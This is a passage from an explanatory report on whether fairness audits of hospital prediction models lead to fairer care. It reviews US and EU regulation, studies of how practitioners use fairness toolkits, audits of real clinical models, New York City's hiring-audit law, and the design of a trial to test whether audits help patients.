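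The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device. US law excludes some decision support software from that category if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves instead of relying mainly on the software. In a January 2025 draft guidance for AI devices, the FDA recommends that manufacturers report performance for relevant patient groups. Of the US documents, this draft comes closest to recommending the calculations that fairness toolkits perform. But FDA guidance is not binding and is addressed to manufacturers, so it gives hospital committees no duties.

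The European Union's AI Act treats AI in most medical devices that need outside certification as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, and take appropriate steps to prevent or reduce them. They may use sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose under strict conditions. Auditors need such data because they can't compare groups that the records don't identify. Where appropriate, developers must also describe in the instructions how the system performs for particular groups.

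Under the EU AI Act, hospitals that use a high-risk system must monitor it. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the developer and the authorities. The act does not define how large a gap between groups would count as such a risk. These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The act as adopted in 2024 set August 2027 as the start date for these devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028 at the latest.

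| Instrument | Who has the duty | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTI-1 model cards | Developers of certified records software | Disclosure, plus risk management | Ends on 28 December |
| Section 1557 rule | Hospitals and others receiving federal health funds | Action: reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination | In force |
| FDA draft guidance of 2025 | Makers of AI medical devices | Recommends measurement by patient group | Not binding |
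| EU AI Act, developers | Developers of high-risk systems | Examination of data for bias, action to reduce it, and disclosure | Not yet applicable to medical devices |
| EU AI Act, hospitals | Hospitals using high-risk systems | Monitoring, and suspension if the system presents a risk | Not yet applicable to medical devices |

None of these instruments sets a maximum gap in error rates. A US hospital that finds the readmission model's 20-point gap can keep using the model while it adds outreach for group B, and it could probably defend that choice as a reasonable effort. Its position would be harder to defend if nobody had signed or answered the flagged report.

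## Whether audits lead to fairer deployed systems

An audit can improve patients' health only if six steps succeed. Someone has to use the tool, use it correctly and find a real gap. The finding then has to change a decision about the model, the decision has to change patients' care, and the new care has to narrow a difference in health. If each step succeeded four times in five, given that the earlier ones had, all six would succeed about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Nobody knows the real figures. Most of the evidence concerns the early steps and comes largely from surveys and observation of researchers and software developers.

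### Who uses the tools

The national survey of US hospitals does not show how they check their models for bias, but a smaller survey of researchers in the Netherlands gives more detail. Between February and August 2025, *From Awareness to Action* (Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab, 2026) surveyed 73 researchers who work with machine learning and public health. It found that 79% had little to moderate familiarity with algorithmic fairness, by their own report, and about 70% had little or no access to training in it. Two thirds used sensitivity analyses to look for bias, but only 10 of the 73 used fairness metrics. Most did little or nothing to reduce bias (72%) or to monitor fairness over time (81%).

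The paper also states that 26% took corrective action when they found bias. That figure combines 11 people who suggested corrections with eight who made one immediately, so only 11% reported making a correction.

Altamirano and colleagues call the survey exploratory and warn against treating its percentages as estimates for all such researchers. People who care about fairness were probably more likely to answer, so familiarity in the field may be even lower than the survey found. Most respondents were researchers or public health staff, not people who run models in hospitals.

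Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024), in *From Expectation to Habit*, surveyed 181 software practitioners to learn why some use fairness toolkits and others don't. They measured each relationship with a standardized coefficient, which is the number of standard deviations the outcome rises when one factor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. Expecting the toolkit to be useful was the best predictor of intending to use it (0.47), followed by habit (0.32). Habit was the best predictor of reported use, and intention was a much weaker one (0.16). The paper's table gives 0.54 for habit as a predictor of reported use, but the test statistic and standard deviation beside it imply about 0.45.

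The result for habit is less informative than it looks, because people who often use a toolkit will naturally call it a habit. The team also favored recruits who already knew about fairness toolkits, so the survey cannot show how common toolkit use is.

Ease of use and employer support had no statistically significant effect. However, in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners and found that fairness was often given lower priority than model performance, deadlines and missing features. Employers set those priorities, and a survey of individuals may not pick up their influence.

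It is also hard to make a habit of using software that nobody maintains. Mim (2025), in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering*, counted 62 open fairness repositories and found that developers were actively maintaining only 20.

### Whether people use them correctly

The most detailed observations of people working with these tools are in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022). Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues recruited practitioners who had faced fairness problems at work but had never used a toolkit. Eleven of them built a model to predict which students needed extra tutoring. They then explored Fairlearn and AIF360 and tried to apply one of them, thinking aloud as they worked.

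Nine of the eleven assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such attributes, without considering that other columns might act as proxies. An auditor who deletes the column altogether also can't compare the groups.

Five of the seven who had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, switched to a yes-or-no prediction because the toolkits supported it better. A hospital team could similarly predict whether a stay will be long instead of how long it will last, but the team would then no longer see errors within the long and short categories.

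Most participants copied code from the tutorials, and only one thought through what the choice of metric or sensitive attribute implied. Copying is normal in programming, but the settings in the examples may not suit an audit. For instance, one Fairlearn example produces a 68% confidence interval.

The study's eleven participants were beginners who had about an hour each, so it shows which mistakes people make but not how often experienced auditors make them. A hospital's first auditor may well be a beginner too, though. In a separate survey by Deng and colleagues, only five of 31 respondents said their organization had a defined process for dealing with fairness, and 14 of 24 said they would look for the fastest available solution.

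A more recent study tested people with no technical background, who are closer to the members of a hospital committee. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a fairness dashboard to 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. The dashboard used synthetic data with known biases to describe an algorithm that suggests vacancies to job seekers. Most participants identified the most disadvantaged group, and those who spent longer on the task did better.

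However, participants' median score on a test of how the dashboard and its metrics work rose only from 39.6% before the tasks to 43.2% afterwards. Their confidence in their understanding reflected how familiar they had been with the subject beforehand, not how well they scored. The dashboard's home page lists the three groups with the worst results, so a user can find a badly served group without understanding the metrics.

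A hospital committee member who reads that the readmission model works worst for group B can ask what the hospital plans to do about it. To decide whether to change the threshold, the member also has to understand that missed patients and needless calls are different errors. Verheyden and colleagues recommend building checks of users' understanding into such tools before people rely on them for higher-stakes decisions.

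### Is a fairness audit just a box to tick?

Critics worry that toolkits reduce fairness to a task that an organization can complete without changing anything. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023), an analysis of 27 AI ethics toolkits including Fairlearn, provides some support for this. It found that most presented ethics as technical work for individual engineers and data scientists. Many included instructions to involve the people affected by a system, but few covered how to find them or give them any influence. The toolkits also offered little help to an employee whose managers might not welcome the results.

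The criticism is that a toolkit defines fairness work mostly as calculation, which an employee can do without having any power over the product. The organization can then present the calculation as evidence that it takes fairness seriously. In the readmission example, the hospital could run an audit every year, file the report, and continue making the same phone calls.

This analysis covers the work that the toolkits' documentation requires of people, not what organizations do with the results. Wong and colleagues also collected the toolkits in 2021, before the current clinical packages existed. FairCareAI's governance report has a section for sign-off, and HEAAL, the Health AI Partnership's list of steps, specifies who is needed for each step. Both address part of the problem, but neither gives a data scientist the authority to stop a model.

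Defenders of audits can reply that a routine check is better than none. For example, *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) reports that hundreds of US hospitals were using a sepsis model made by Epic, a large vendor of hospital records software, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors and nurses could not notice these error rates because they see one alert at a time. A simple yearly count of missed cases and false alarms could have revealed the problem.

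*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) argues that the lack of systematic ways to evaluate models for bias is even more concerning than biased results. Deng and colleagues also see a role for checklists, which medicine and aviation already use both to guide tasks and to prompt conversations. If habit drives use, as Voria and colleagues suggest, making audits routine may be the best way to get people to do them.

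The sepsis model failed so badly overall that almost any check would have caught it. Poor performance for one group is easier to miss, and if the group is small, a model with a 20-point gap could easily pass. The hospital might then be less likely to look again than if it had never checked. The defenders' reply is convincing for audits that report the smallest gap they could have detected and name someone who must respond to a failure, but it is much weaker for audits that report only a pass.

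### What audits of real models have measured

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually complete account of an audit at Stanford's health system, including how much work it took. The audit examined two models, Epic's End-of-Life Index and one of Stanford's own, that predict whether a patient will die within a year. Doctors can use the predictions to choose patients for advance care planning, a conversation about what treatment a seriously ill person would want.

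The team asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one year, or two years in primary care, because waiting to see who died would have delayed the audit by a year or more. If a clinician answered "no", the team counted the patient as one the model should have flagged.

| Setting | Model | Patients or stays | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | Epic | 338 | 9% | 37% |
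| Inpatient oncology | Epic | 150 | 21% | 27% |
| Inpatient oncology | Stanford | 114 | 75% | 89% |
| Hospital medicine | Epic | 305 | 11% | 20% |
| Hospital medicine | Stanford | 225 | 38% | 69% |

At least 76% of flags matched the clinicians' judgments in every setting, but the Epic model missed most of the patients the clinicians identified. The comparison somewhat favors Stanford's model, because clinicians could see its flags when they answered, and one of the two oncologists occasionally consulted them.

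The clinicians' answers are also an imperfect substitute for data on who died. In earlier studies, the question identified from 12% to 93% of the patients who went on to die. If doctors and a model both underestimated the risk for the same group, they would agree, and the audit would not reveal the error.

The most striking apparent gap was in oncology. Among Hispanic or Latino men with race recorded as "Other", doctors had answered "no" for 13 stays, and Epic's model flagged none of them. The paper gives a confidence interval of 0% to 0% for this sensitivity, which cannot be right. The team used a bootstrap, and resampling 13 misses can only produce misses. An exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 25%. The corrected interval overlaps the one for all patients (18% to 34%), so the difference would not be significant by the team's own test. The evidence is weaker still because some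 patients had more than one stay and the team compared many groups. The result is a good reason to collect more data on these patients, but it does not establish that a gap exists or how large it is.

Later studies have tested the same index on far more people. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* lists one study of 215,731 adults aged 65 or over, with an AUROC of 0.82, and another of 1,283 Stanford patients with metastatic cancer, with an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC measures how well the index ranks patients overall, so these results do not show whether it misses Hispanic men.

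The Stanford audit took 115 person-hours, about three weeks of full-time work, spread over eight to ten months. The most common obstacles were poor demographic data and lack of access to data. At the same rate of about 58 hours per model, a hospital with a dozen models would need about 690 hours, or roughly four months of one person's time. Repeat audits should take less time because the code and data links already exist, but a small hospital might still struggle to find anyone to do them.

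Lu and colleagues then presented the results to clinicians who had a say in using the models. All ten who answered a survey said that performance by subgroup would affect their decision, and nine said the same of calibration. This is encouraging, but the decision-makers named in the paper are also among its authors, and the answers describe what clinicians intended to do. The study measured model error against clinicians' judgment, but not whether more patients had the conversation or whether their care at the end of life matched their wishes.

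New York City's public hospital system tested fixes as well as auditing its models. In *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*, Mackin, Major and colleagues (2025) audited one model that predicts urgent visits for asthma and another that predicts unplanned readmissions, comparing false negative rates by race and ethnicity, sex, language and insurance. The largest disparities were by race and ethnicity in the asthma model and by insurance in the readmission model.

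The team set three conditions for a successful fix. The gap in false negative rates had to fall below 5 percentage points for every subgroup, accuracy could fall by no more than 10%, and the number of alerts could change by no more than 20%. The limit on alerts is sensible because staff have to respond to them. Separate thresholds for each group met all three conditions, while reject option classification did not. Separate thresholds also did better than most of FairSelect's attempted fixes, although setting them by race raises the legal question that US hospitals already face. The team measured model error before and after each fix, so the study does not show how clinicians responded to the new alerts or whether fewer patients ended up in the emergency department.

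*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) examined three common readmission models using 10.6 million discharges from Maryland and Florida. With that many discharges, an audit can estimate error rates precisely even for fairly small groups. But even a dataset this large cannot show which patients a nurse would have called, or whether the call would have helped.

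Gupta, Sasaki and Crase, in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, used past records to audit a model at UC Davis Health in California and compared its predictions by race and neighborhood. They conclude that their framework makes care fairer, which may be true, but differences in a model's predictions are not evidence of it.

Hospitals have changed their practice in at least one case. In *Improving patient outcomes*, Morse, Goldsack and Heavener describe how health systems in New York City began removing race modifiers, which change a formula's result according to the patient's race. They call this a success and want to extend it across the country. The account comes from people leading or funding the effort, and the change came through a coalition organized by the city's health department, not through a fairness toolkit. The case shows that hospitals can agree to drop a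 biased formula. Whether patients then got better care is a separate question, as it was for the corrected version of the cost-based score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

### What happened when a city made audits compulsory

Hospitals do most of this work voluntarily, and a legal requirement might have more effect. New York City introduced one for hiring with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. Employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects or favorably scores people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that the tool is being used. The law doesn't limit how large the gaps between groups can be or require employers to reduce them.

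For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the audits and notices required by New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates automated hiring tools. They found published audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and the required notices from 13 (3.3%). The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgment or substantially assist it, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore can't tell an employer that is ignoring the law from one that is exempt.

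A December 2025 report by New York State's comptroller examined enforcement. The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above the four-fifths limit of 0.8. The tools may have treated groups similarly, but selective publication could also produce this pattern. Suppose half of all employers have a tool with a ratio below 0.8. If 1% of them publish their audits and 10% of the other employers do, about 91% of published audits will show a ratio of 0.8 or higher.

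Neither investigation measured who got hired. Some employers may have fixed or dropped a tool after a bad audit, and a count of published reports would not show that. The law's only demonstrated effect was a small number of public reports.

Hospitals have some advantages over employers because they keep records of patient outcomes and many already have committees that review models. But two features of the hiring law would cause problems in any setting. The organization using the tool decides whether the law applies, and nobody has to act on a bad result. A hospital system could avoid the first problem by keeping a central list of models that need an audit, so that departments could not exempt their own.

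### A trial that could settle the question

To find out whether audits help patients, researchers would have to assign the audits at random. The trial could assign whole hospitals, each already using a similar model, to three arms.

| Arm | What the hospital receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Audit with a duty to act | An independent audit with a limit on the gap, set in advance | If the gap exceeds the limit, change the model, add outreach or suspend the model within 90 days, then repeat the audit |
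| Audit alone | The same audit | Nothing |
| Usual practice | No audit from the trial | Nothing |

Comparing audit alone with usual practice would show whether information is enough to change care, and comparing the two audit arms would show what the duty adds. If the critics of toolkits are right, audit alone should have little effect on care.

The trial would need to measure both access to care and health, because a hospital could improve access without affecting health. In the readmission example, 200 of every 1,000 patients in group B would return without any calls, and the model flags 120 of them. If an audit leads the hospital to reach 160, access among patients who need a call rises from 60% to 80%. But if a call prevents one return in four, the readmission rate falls only from 17% to 16%.

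For an 80% chance of detecting each change at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 390 group B discharges per arm for access and about 21,600 for readmissions. Patients at the same hospital tend to have similar results, so each additional patient adds less information. With 500 group B discharges per hospital and a typical correlation of 0.01 between patients at the same hospital, the number needed for readmissions rises to about 130,000 discharges per arm, or 260 hospitals. Adjusting for each hospital's earlier readmission rate would reduce this, but the trial would still be very large.

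The choice of health measure also matters. In this example, group A's readmission rate is 24% after the calls, so when group B's rate falls from 17% to 16%, the gap between the groups grows from 7 points to 8. Measuring only that gap would make this improvement look like a failure. A better measure is the share of preventable readmissions that the hospital prevents, which is 80% in group A and rises from 60% to 80% in group B.

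Researchers would have to estimate who needed a call, and the estimates would be most reliable at hospitals that randomly choose which eligible patients to call.

Other difficulties are practical or ethical:

- Many hospitals in the usual-practice arm would already be checking some models for bias, which would make the trial's audits look less effective than they would be against no checks at all.
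- Hospitals in different arms may share a vendor. If one hospital's audit persuades the vendor to update the model everywhere, the difference between the arms disappears.
- The hospitals that volunteer are likely to have stronger governance than most, so the results might not apply to a small hospital with no data scientist.
- The researchers have to measure gaps in every arm, so they may learn that a hospital's model is failing a group of patients while the trial design tells them to say nothing. An independent safety board would need a limit beyond which it informs the hospital.

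A staggered trial would ease the ethical problem because every hospital would eventually get the audit and the duty to act on its findings, but a random draw would decide when. This would probably also make recruitment easier, though researchers would have to separate the effect of the audits from other changes over time, such as new software or a bad flu season.

A much smaller experiment could test within weeks whether audit findings affect committees' decisions. Researchers could send hospital committees the same audit of an invented model and count how many ask for changes. They could randomly vary whether a committee must respond in writing, or whether it receives FairCareAI's short report or the full one with confidence intervals. If most committees approve a model that misses twice as large a share of patients in one group as in another, there would be little reason to expect audits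 alone to change care.
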